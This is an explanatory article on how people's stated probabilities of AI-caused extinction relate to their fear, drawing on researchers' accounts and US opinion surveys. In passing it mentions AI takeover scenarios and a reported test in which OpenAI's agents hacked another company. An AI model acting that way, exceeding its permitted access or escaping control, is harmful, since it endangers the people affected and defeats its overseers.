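# How Belief in AI Existential Risk Relates to Fear of It

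## Stated probabilities of AI extinction and the feelings that go with them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, executives and commentators often state this risk as a percentage. Some people who give a high percentage report little fear, while others are afraid of an outcome they call unlikely.

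A researcher might tell a friend that she sees a 20% chance of AI killing everyone, yet sleep well. If the friend asks whether she means it, he may be asking how confident she is. He could judge that from how she arrived at the figure and whether she would stand by it. Or he may be asking whether the danger feels real to her, which he could not learn from an argument about AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, has the same doubt about other people who talk about extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he says that they often don't believe everyone will die, but that he does think it is the most likely outcome.

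### What a p(doom) figure means

A credence is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of five. A credence doesn't include how the person feels about the outcome, so two people can have the same credence in rain even if one dreads it and the other, who has a field to water, hopes for it.

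P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Critics object that the number isn't based on data. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to an otherwise wild claim. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to create modern neural networks, partly agrees. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Hinton gave CNN a figure of 10 to 20% in August 2026 and said that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Both remarks concern how well founded a credence is, but a person can sincerely hold a credence that is poorly founded. Hinton's "gut feeling" is also a hunch about likelihood, not fear.

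However, a stated probability may not reflect the speaker's own confidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a standard survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models were probably averaging what humans had written, and he declines to treat their outputs as beliefs. Similarly, people who say 10% because informed people say it may never have asked how confident they themselves are.

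### Why two figures may not be comparable

Expert estimates of existential risk from AI range from about 0 to almost 100%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that the probability is effectively zero. In September 2026, Scribner gave Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99% and cited LeCun's view that doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner also listed Elon Musk at around 20% and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25%.

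Part of this spread is real disagreement. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions fell into two clusters, with some experts seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. The sample was small and only about a tenth of those he approached answered, but the clusters make it unlikely that the extremes are just random error. Another part of the spread comes from people estimating the probabilities of different events.

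Some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, but humanity could also survive and permanently lose its prospects, so a consistent person never gives extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe. The gap can be wide. In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put about 20% on an AI takeover and about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and either number could be reported as his p(doom).

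Deadlines work in the same way, since whatever happens within ten years also happens within a hundred. In April 2025, Hinton saw a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over", and named no date (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). In September 2026, he told BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Though the percentages are similar, the later claim is much stronger because it concerns a worse outcome and sets a deadline, although calling an estimate reasonable is slightly weaker than adopting it.

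Many estimates also depend on a condition, most often that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. The rule for removing the condition is:

P(doom) = P(superintelligence) × P(doom if superintelligence) + P(no superintelligence) × P(doom if no superintelligence)

A person who thinks doom is 50% likely if superintelligence arrives, thinks superintelligence is 40% likely to arrive by some date, and sees no other route to doom puts the overall probability for that date at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. She could truthfully give an interviewer either 50% or 20%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss in an interview covered by SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. When he posted the 50% figure in October 2026, he made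 it conditional on superintelligence coming into existence.

A stated probability also depends on how far the speaker has deferred to others. Hinton said in June 2024 that his independent impression was above 50%, but that he came down to 10 to 20% after taking other people's opinions into account. This may be the most important ambiguity when studying feelings, because a person's fear may not follow the figure they reached by deferring to others.

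Surveys remove some of these difficulties by asking everyone in the same words. The best known is by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its newest round. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a Harvard audience that answered nearly the same question. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports the results of a poll of Nordic experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collects ratings of 24 AI risks.

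| Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kauk |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard | Nearly the same, with the word "unimpeded" added | None | Median in the 40–60% band, mean 50.5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
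| 50 Nordic researchers and experts, 2026 | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control | 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some thought an estimate impossible | Omni |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion lost | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |

The researchers' answers varied widely around the median. Kauk notes that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0 to 70%. In the 2024 round, about half the researchers gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. Only a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies. The Harvard audience's median was about ten times that of the researchers in 2023, and one likely reason is that the audience chose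 to attend a discussion of the danger.

Readers could easily miss that the last row of the table concerns a million deaths, or about one person in eight thousand, rather than extinction. Scribner's article nevertheless prints a chart of these ratings, with 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, above its list of individual p(doom) figures.

### Feelings and how to measure them

Affect is any feeling, from a faint sense that something is good or bad to a full emotion. Fear is an emotional response to something perceived as a danger to oneself or to what one cares about. Acute fear brings a pounding heart and an urge to get away. Worry is repeated anxious thought about a possible bad outcome, and it can last for months with little physical effect. Emotional conviction is the feeling that a danger is real, which is different from judging it probable.

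Hinton separates his probability estimate from the feeling that goes with it. In the interview that Nolan describes, he gave his estimate of 10 to 20%, called it a wild guess, and then said the best way to "understand it emotionally" is to think of humanity as the owner of a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless very sure that the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up. The comparison is meant to help people feel the danger and adds no information about the odds.

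Nearly everything researchers know about fear of AI comes from self-report. Pollsters ask people how worried they are and offer a few answers, from "not at all" to "very". Psychologists have longer forms, such as the Penn State Worry Questionnaire, which asks people how typical of them sixteen statements about worrying are, but it measures a general tendency to worry rather than worry about a particular thing. Self-report is inexpensive, and it is the only direct way to learn how something feels. Its accuracy depends on memory, on what people are willing to admit, and on whether respondents mean the same thing by "somewhat worried". Emotional conviction has no established scale under that name, so researchers who want to study it have to ask how real, close or vivid the danger seems.

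In the laboratory, psychologists also measure physical signs of fear, such as sweating, which makes the skin conduct electricity better, a faster heartbeat, and a harder blink at a sudden noise while looking at something threatening. These signals are difficult to fake, but people's palms sweat when they are excited as well as when they are afraid. The measures also work best with an immediate threat, such as a spider in the room or an expected shock, so they are poorly suited to fear of a catastrophe that may come in ten years.

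The remaining evidence is behaviour, such as what people avoid, pay for, give up or prepare for. Its advantage as evidence is that it requires some sacrifice. But a person may act on a danger out of duty without feeling afraid, or feel afraid and do nothing because nothing seems likely to help.

### Four patterns

Talk of people who "believe in doom but aren't scared" runs together several different conditions.

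A person can assign a high probability to extinction from AI and feel little fear. She might say 20%, be able to picture what that means, and remain calm without sensing that anything is missing from her reaction. Many people think about their own death in old age this way, as certain and not especially upsetting.

Another person gives the same 20%, but the danger feels unreal to him. He has followed the argument and can find no fault in it, yet he lacks emotional conviction. He often notices this and may be troubled by it. People who have just received a grave diagnosis sometimes describe a similar state, in which they understand the doctor's words but feel nothing.

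Fear that someone feels and then sets aside can look like no fear at all from outside. A researcher may be frightened for a week after reading a new result, or every night at three, and spend her working day on something else. If a pollster reaches her at noon, she may report no worry, so her answer may depend on whether the question covers today or the past month. People may also hide their fear. According to International Business Times, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, says that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private.

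In the reverse case, a person thinks extinction is unlikely but fears it strongly. Someone might put the risk at 1% and still lie awake over it. Similarly, many nervous flyers know that a crash is very unlikely, but knowing this doesn't calm them. Calling 1% "low" means only that the person considers extinction improbable. It leaves open whether a 1% chance of everyone dying is a small matter.

A survey with one question about the probability of AI extinction and one about worry can identify people who think extinction is likely and lie awake over it. But it groups together three kinds of people who report a high probability and little worry: those who are calm about the danger, those to whom it doesn't feel real, and those who were frightened as recently as last night. To tell them apart, an interviewer has to ask whether the danger feels real and when the person last felt afraid.

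### How the question reached the public in September 2026

The risk of human extinction from AI was for years a topic for AI researchers and the people around them. It reached a general audience on 8 September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's resignation message. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that he was giving his personal view of future systems. He later said that the risk from present models remained low.

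Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Hinton, Musk and Amodei had all given similar or higher numbers before. This time, though, the speaker was a serving head of safety research at a leading company, and he said "kill all humans" where others had spoken of things going badly. He also said it weeks after news that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company during a test. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in the same week Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, without giving a percentage.

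Axios offers an explanation for why people inside and outside the companies reacted so differently to the 10% figure. Among researchers, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compared it to boarding a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, which nobody would do.

Many listeners doubted that the speakers meant it. Coxon had expected this, since he wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in his post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. The Los Angeles Times reported that some cynics said the big companies play up the danger to attract regulation that would keep new competitors out. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) records the suspicion that the companies use worst-case scenarios to make their own work look important. These suspicions are based on what the speakers stand to gain, so they would apply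 equally to a speaker who was visibly terrified.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) considers how the audience responds to such warnings. It describes a reader who sees Hubinger's warning, perhaps mentions it to someone nearby, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. That reader may be calm, may find the warning unreal, or may have been frightened for a few minutes before turning to the email.

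## What AI researchers say they feel

Several people who work on AI, or on the danger it may pose, have publicly described their feelings about that danger. The fullest accounts come from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, and from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. All three say their feelings lagged behind something they already understood, but the lag had different causes.

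### Carlsmith: a danger he couldn't picture

In a 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith recalls first hearing about AI risk in 2013, from someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he talked to more people and read *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that made the argument widely known. He decided that the argument was strong enough to take seriously and that the stakes were high, but he says he wasn't "viscerally worried".

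His main explanation is that he couldn't imagine an AI catastrophe. When he thought of nuclear war, he saw flames and charred cities, and when he thought of a pandemic, he saw hazmat suits and body bags. For AI, he could think only of nanobots, which he wasn't good at imagining. He remembers looking at farmland from a bus and wondering whether he was supposed to picture it covered in computers. Late one night at the Institute, where he worked in 2017 and 2018, he asked someone in the kitchen how to imagine AI killing them, and the person answered "whirling knives".

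Carlsmith met some people in the field who were terrified or depressed, but many others he met weren't. He didn't think these others were shielding their mental health, at least not consciously. He says they were convinced intellectually but still expected normal life at a gut level. By "gut" he means a quick, felt reaction, unlike Hinton's "gut feeling" about the odds.

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. In 2022 he raised this to more than 10%, partly because of how scared he expected to feel if highly capable AI systems arrived. His 5% estimate implied that he would then put the danger at only about 8%, and he expected to be more scared than that. The fear he expected to feel therefore influenced his estimate, so his credence and his feelings were not independent.

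Carlsmith's gut reaction changed when he used the AI models of 2023. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised, and he compares the feeling to a fire alarm. The same thing had happened when he first spoke aloud to an AI that answered in a human-sounding voice, although he had known about voice assistants for years. He also had a nightmare about the launch of a new AI system, which wrote each guest a message showing impossible knowledge of them. In the dream he thought, "it's just like they said". When he woke, he realised that "they" were the people who worry about AI, and that he was one of them.

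By the time he wrote the essay, he was more afraid, but nanobots and the word "singularity" still seemed abstract to him, unlike the dirty car outside his window. He suspects he had been making a mistake all along, since he had predicted most of what frightened him in 2023.

### Bengio: a danger that implicated his own work

On 31 May 2023, the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never said this to anyone. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people in the field, especially those who, like him, had built an identity around doing something useful for humanity. He gave a longer account later that year in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

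Bengio had read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of building AI that doesn't behave as humans intend. He writes that he understood Russell's argument intellectually but hadn't digested emotionally what it meant for himself and his career. He went on feeling good about his research and chose to ignore the possibility of catastrophic outcomes.

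Bengio's experience sounds like Carlsmith's, but Bengio's beliefs in 2019 were different. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and existential risk would only become relevant in the distant future. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. Those beliefs gave him little reason to be frightened, so at least part of his calm was consistent with them.

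When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. But within a month or two he was increasingly impressed by its command of language and by how often it appeared to reason. GPT-4 then made clear progress on deliberate reasoning, which he had expected to be the main obstacle, and it probably did so without a fundamentally new design. He had also spent more than two years on a method of his own that might close the same gap. He changed his estimate of when human-level AI will arrive from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. The essay does not estimate the probability of catastrophe.

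His concern grew through the winter and spring of 2023. He writes that he thinks a lot about his grandson, then 20 months old, and can't ignore the empathy he feels for the boy and for everyone else whose life may be damaged or destroyed. He calls it horrible even to entertain these thoughts, and some days he wishes he could brush them away.

Bengio explains the delay by saying that accepting the argument would have threatened his self-image. Most people want to see themselves as good and their work as worthwhile, and doing so gives them the energy to carry on. A researcher who accepts that AI may be catastrophic has to consider that he has spent his career contributing to the danger. Bengio thinks people in this position tend to push the idea away or find comfort in reassuring arguments. He offers this as one reason why leading researchers disagree so strongly about the risk, and adds that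 biases probably still affect his own thinking.

The self-image explanation fits Bengio, who had worked on AI since 1986. It fits Carlsmith less well, because he had no career in building AI to defend and still didn't feel the danger for about ten years. So concern for one's self-image can't be the only cause, though it could act alongside a failure of imagination. Carlsmith's impression that his colleagues weren't protecting themselves is only weak evidence against Bengio's explanation, because the process Bengio describes may be unconscious.

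### Hinton: calm for himself, not for his children

In a June 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Hinton said that he often gives a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping humans out, and that this was "just gut" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). He said he had been slow to see the danger, which others had recognised 20 years earlier. He changed his mind because of the argument that copies of a digital system can share what they learn by averaging their connection strengths, and so exchange information billions of times faster than people can by talking.

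Later the conversation turned to how hard it is to come to terms emotionally with threats one recognizes intellectually. Hinton said he hadn't yet come to terms with what superintelligence could do to his children's future. "I'm okay. I'm 77," he said, and added that he would be "out of here soon". He said he didn't like to think about what could happen to his children, nephews, nieces and younger friends, because it could be awful.

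Hinton's age can explain why he is calm about himself. In the same interview he guessed that superintelligence would arrive in 10 to 20 years, when he would be between 87 and 97. Someone his age can have a p(doom) of 20% and think it much less likely that he will live to see the catastrophe. His feelings about his children are harder to interpret. He is probably afraid for them, because he says that he avoids thinking about the danger, and people don't usually avoid thoughts that don't upset them. But his remark that he hasn't come to terms with it could also mean that it doesn't yet feel real to him.

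The phrase "come to terms" also suggests loss. Hinton had already discussed in February 2025 how his experience of grief informs his thinking about the future of AI, according to the episode description on Metacast's *The Story* (2025).

He was much more direct about a smaller danger. He told Bartlett that cyberattacks scare him and that they are one of the few areas where he has radically changed what he does. He described a specific attack, in which someone brings down a Canadian bank and sells the shares it holds for its customers. He said that an AI that took over could get rid of people in many ways, all of them nasty, but he didn't choose one. This resembles Carlsmith's contrast between body bags and nanobots.

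By October 2026 Hinton was stating his fear openly. When The Telegraph asked whether he feared the future of AI, he said, "Yes, because I have children," as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). A few weeks later he told The Guardian that he doesn't consider himself a doomer. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian report on the interview, explains that he doesn't think AI will necessarily exterminate humanity and still believes it could bring a bright future. The two answers are compatible, because someone who gives a 10 to 20% chance of catastrophe can think humanity will probably survive and still be afraid.

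### Musk: a remark about work, not extinction

During the podcast, Bartlett played a clip of Elon Musk. The Singju Post's transcript prints part of Musk's answer under Hinton's name, including Musk's statement that he needs a "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to stay motivated. Metacast's transcript of the episode, *Godfather of AI*, has no speaker labels. Readers of either transcript could easily conclude that Hinton copes with the risk of extinction by pretending not to believe in it.

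The words come from an interview that Musk gave to David Faber of CNBC on 16 May 2023. Faber asked Musk how he advises his children about their careers. Musk imagined a good outcome, in which AI is benign and can do anything people ask, and wondered how anyone would find meaning in life if AI could do their job better than they could. He said that thinking about this too hard was dispiriting. He questioned whether it made sense to put "blood, sweat and tears" into his companies and give up time with family and friends if AI would eventually do all of that work, but he sets the question aside so that he can keep working.

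So we can't infer from the remark how Musk feels about extinction. Earlier in the interview, Faber asked him for the percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity. Musk declined to give a number and said that the chance was hopefully small but "not zero". In the April 2025 interview covered by Fortune, Hinton said he unfortunately agreed with Musk that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over. Combining this later estimate with the 2023 remark would suggest that Musk believes in a serious risk of extinction and deliberately suppresses the thought, which may be true but isn't what he told Faber.

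Musk's remark is still useful because it describes a technique. He says he works as though one of his beliefs about the future were false, because dwelling on it would sap his motivation. A person could do the same with a belief about extinction, and so appear untroubled while giving extinction a high probability.

### People who are openly afraid

In an October 2025 talk, also published as an essay, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described himself as both optimistic about AI and deeply afraid of it. He recalled seeing shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find that the creatures are real. He was afraid because AI systems seem to develop more complicated goals as they become more capable, and because they had begun, in a small way, to help design their successors.

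Clark gives no probability of catastrophe, so nobody can check whether his fear is in proportion to the risk he sees. But he doesn't describe any gap between what he thinks and what he feels. He presents his fear as a reasonable response to something he has observed at work, and he wants other people to share it.

Bengio, writing in 2023, comes closest to describing a constant fear. He says such thoughts did not have a hold on his conscious mind before that year. But he also says he wishes them gone on "some days", which suggests that the feeling varied in strength.

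Other statements by laboratory staff that sound fearful are about belief. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Darik News' *„Страхувам се за децата си“* (2026). Evan Hubinger publicly endorsed that message, also referring to what he and his colleagues earnestly believe. Both men wanted to show that the belief was sincere, and neither statement describes how it feels to hold it.

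### People who are openly calm

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, published a blog essay in March 2023 on why he wasn't terrified of AI. He was on leave at OpenAI at the time, working on AI safety. He gave about a 2% chance that the current race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He also admitted that he would accept some risk of catastrophe, perhaps as much as 2%, in return for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

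Aaronson's feelings seem to follow from his estimates. He sees a small chance of disaster and a similar chance of rescue, and he places a high value on what AI might discover. But his 2% isn't very far from the 5% Carlsmith gave in 2021, so the two men differed mostly over whether such a figure called for fear. Carlsmith treated his lack of fear as a puzzle and spent years trying to resolve it, while Aaronson treated his as a conclusion he could defend.

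Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic people in the field, is calm in a different way. Hinton described him to Bartlett as confident that AI will wipe everyone out if anybody builds it, and called that position extreme. In a December 2025 essay about how he stays sane, Yudkowsky wrote that when journalists ask how he is coping with the end of the world, he usually tells them that he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that it isn't about him. He also described sanity as something he had simply decided on. He doesn't claim to feel nothing or say that the danger seems unreal.

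### Sorting the accounts

The table compares each account with four patterns: calm despite believing the risk is high, a danger that seems probable but feels unreal, fear that the person sets aside, and strong fear of something the person calls unlikely. Several accounts fit none of these patterns because the speaker's feelings and beliefs roughly agree.

| Speaker and time | Stated probability | Reported feeling | Closest pattern |
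|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, before 2023 | 5% by 2070, then over 10% | Convinced, but the danger seemed abstract | The danger feels unreal |
| Carlsmith, 2023 | As above | More afraid, though some of it still seemed abstract | Between unreality and fear in line with belief |
| Bengio, 2019 | None; he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away | Good about his work; looked the other way | Partly unreal, partly calm in line with belief |
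| Bengio, 2023 | None | Horror, and thoughts that he wished away | Fear in line with belief |
| Hinton, June 2025 | 10–20%, no date | Calm for himself; avoided thinking about his children's future | Fear set aside |
| Hinton, autumn 2026 | 10% within a decade "not unreasonable" | Afraid, because he has children | Depends on whether 10% is low |
| Musk, May 2023 | Hopefully small, not zero | Dispirited by the thought that his work may become pointless | None; the feeling isn't about extinction |
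| Clark, October 2025 | None | Deeply afraid, and optimistic | Fear in line with belief |
| Aaronson, March 2023 | About 2% | Not terrified | Calm in line with belief |
| Yudkowsky, December 2025 | Close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence | Steady by decision | Calm despite a high probability |

Carlsmith is the only clear example of someone who thinks the danger is substantial but to whom it feels unreal. He is also the only speaker who reports both a numerical estimate of the risk and the missing feeling for the same period. Bengio's sentence about Russell's book closely resembles Carlsmith's description of himself, so Bengio's case would look just as clear if he had not said what he believed about timing.

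Whether Hinton's fear in 2026 seems out of proportion to his belief depends on what counts as a high probability. His 10% is low compared with the 99% that some of his colleagues give, which makes him someone who strongly fears an unlikely event, but it is enormous compared with the risk people accept when they board a plane, and by that standard his fear seems unsurprising. None of the other speakers resembles the nervous flyer who is terrified of a tiny risk. Such people may well exist, but they have less reason to publish an essay about their fear.

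Carlsmith, Bengio and Hinton each have two rows in the table because they describe different feelings at different times. A single answer from any of them would have reflected only one of those times. A pollster who surveyed Carlsmith in 2018 and again in 2023 would have classified him differently each time.

### How far the testimony can be trusted

Carlsmith's essay is good evidence that someone can accept the argument for a substantial risk from AI, work on that risk for years and not feel it, but weak evidence of how common this is. He says he met "lots of people" like himself, but he doesn't say how many, and he met them mainly through his work on the subject. People who found the fear unbearable may have left the field or never entered it.

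The people who describe their feelings in public are an unusual group. They are articulate, most are well known, and reporters repeatedly ask some of them how they feel. Hinton appears in many accounts because he gives many interviews. An engineer who sees a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI and feels nothing in particular about it has no obvious occasion to say so.

Many of the speakers are trying to persuade their audience. Hinton told Bartlett that his main mission now is to warn people how dangerous AI could be. Bengio signed an open letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. Clark helps run Anthropic, which takes part in debates about regulation. Soon after his essay appeared, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of fear-mongering to shape regulation in its favour. Advocates can be sincerely afraid, but an expression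 of fear that supports their message is weaker evidence of what they feel than an admission that doesn't help it. By that standard, Hinton's "I'm okay" deserves more trust than most. So does Carlsmith's statement that he wasn't viscerally worried, because it could embarrass someone whose job was to take the risk seriously.

Descriptions of other people's feelings are even less reliable. Hinton told The Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks and don't care about them, because they want the money. Coxon, however, claims that executives express fear in private. The two men may have had different executives in mind, but if they meant the same ones, at least one of them has misjudged people whose work he knows well.

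Published accounts sometimes distort what researchers say they feel. The BBC's headline attributed to Bengio a feeling that he disowned, and the Singju Post attributed Musk's state of mind to Hinton. Darik News's headline quoted Hinton as saying "I fear for my children", but his answer in the article is "Yes, because I have children". The change is small, and the headline is probably close to what he meant, but the difference between fearing for one's children and fearing for everyone matters to the question of what a person fears.

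Memory causes a different problem, because most of these accounts describe feelings from years earlier. The psychologist Linda Levine (1997) asked supporters of Ross Perot how they felt when he abruptly withdrew from the US presidential race in July 1992, and after the November election asked them to recall those feelings. Their memories had shifted towards how they saw events by then. If Carlsmith made the same error in 2023, he remembered being more worried than he had been, and the gap between what he believed and what he felt was even larger than he says.

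People can also exaggerate how much they have changed. Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) studied students who took a study skills course that did little to improve their grades. Afterwards, the students remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course seem effective. Someone who believes he has recognized a danger may likewise exaggerate how oblivious he used to be. Bengio and Carlsmith both describe such a change in their essays. Nobody can tell from the essays alone which of the two errors affected their memories, or whether the errors cancel out.

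Misremembering is less of a problem for the probabilities. Carlsmith's 5% is in a 2021 report, so a reader would notice if he misremembered it, but there is no such record of his lack of fear that year. To compare the two properly, researchers would need people to record both their credence and their feelings at the same time, and to repeat this several times over the years.

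## What surveys show about probability and worry

Unlike the researchers' testimony, surveys reach thousands of people who would never publish an essay about their feelings, and they record what people think and feel at the time rather than what they remember years later. But they provide much less detail. A respondent might get one question about probability and one about worry, and many polls include only one of the two.

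### The June 2023 poll

On 2 and 3 June 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 US adults to estimate the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, the mean was 26%, and the most common answer was about 1%. It also asked them how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves or on society, and 68% said they worried "only a little bit" or not at all.

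The three figures for probability can all come from a single set of answers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 30, 50, 55 and 90%. The most common answer is 1%, which two people gave. The median is 15%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 10 and 20. The mean is the total, 260, divided by ten, which is 26%. If the most pessimistic person had said 40% instead of 90%, the mean would drop to 21% and the other two figures would stay the same.

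The real answers were distributed in much the same way. Many people gave answers close to zero, including 13% who saw no chance of extinction, and a long tail of high answers pulled the mean up to 26%. More than half of Americans gave a number below that mean.

These percentages are estimates for the whole country. The respondents came from a website that pays people to take surveys, and Rethink Priorities used a statistical model to adjust for differences from the US population in age, sex, income, party and other traits. The model couldn't adjust for people who never go online, who made up about 7% of adults in 2021.

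### How the question changes the number

In a similar poll in April, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults how likely extinction from AI was, but offered phrases such as "not at all likely" and "moderately likely" instead of percentages. According to the June report, 66% chose "not at all likely". If that phrase means zero, the share of Americans who ruled out extinction fell from 66% to 13% in less than two months. Yet their reported worry hardly changed over that period.

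Part of the difference comes from the time periods the surveys asked about. The April survey asked about the next 10 years and the next 50 years, while the June survey asked about the period up to 2100, which was 77 years away. In April, 9% thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. The June report doesn't specify which period the 66% refers to. It is probably the 10-year period, because if it were the 50-year period, only 12% of adults would be left for "slightly likely".

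The format probably explains much of the rest. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can type 1 into a box, but on a verbal scale the closest option may be "not at all likely". Someone who would type 15% might choose "slightly likely". The two polls could therefore get different results from people with the same beliefs. Rethink Priorities changed the format and the deadline at the same time, so it's impossible to tell exactly how much each contributed to the difference.

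People asked for a percentage can also give answers that aren't estimates. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999) argued that some people write 50% when they mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea. If some of the June respondents did this, the mean was too high. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, found that the format of the question had an even larger effect. When it asked members of the public for a percentage, their median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was a few percent. When it asked for odds and showed them examples of rare events, the median was below one in a million.

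Rankings also depend on the question format. In an April 2023 poll, respondents could name only one event as the most likely cause of human extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. When the polling company YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes, nuclear war rose to 55% and a pandemic to 26%. The two polls were more than two years apart, but a pandemic was probably already many people's second or third choice in 2023. AI could also have been the second or third choice of many people who didn't name it in that poll.

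### Whether the same people see a high risk and worry little

In the June results, half of adults gave extinction a probability of at least 15%, and 68% worried little about it. These could be partly different people, so we can't tell from the population figures alone how many Americans saw a serious risk and hardly worried about it.

These figures do, however, limit how many adults could have given a high probability without worrying much. Half gave a probability of 15% or more, but only 32% worried more than a little, so at least 18% of adults must have given a probability that high while worrying at most a little. That share could have been as high as 50%, if everyone who worried more than a little gave a probability below 15%. If probability and worry were unrelated, it would have been 34%.

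The worry question covered all of AI's negative effects, so a person who reports a lot of worry may be thinking about her job rather than extinction. Low answers are more informative, because someone who hardly worries about any effect of AI presumably hardly worries about extinction either. The 18% is therefore reasonable evidence that a substantial minority of Americans state a high probability and feel little worry, if their percentages express what they think.

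Rethink Priorities used a regression on its April poll to estimate how strongly each answer was associated with worry, holding the other answers constant. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were more worried. So were those who thought extinction within 50 years more likely, but this association was weaker. The belief that AI would become more intelligent than people had the weakest association with worry. The report's text gives this order, but the coefficients appear only in its charts. If the June respondents were similar to those in April, the share who gave a high probability and worried little was probably below 34%.

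Rethink Priorities suggests that people find job loss easier to imagine than extinction, even if they believe extinction might happen. They may also worry more about losing a job because they think they can do something about it. Alternatively, the harm question may measure a general dislike of AI, in which case answers to it would correlate with worry whatever people feared.

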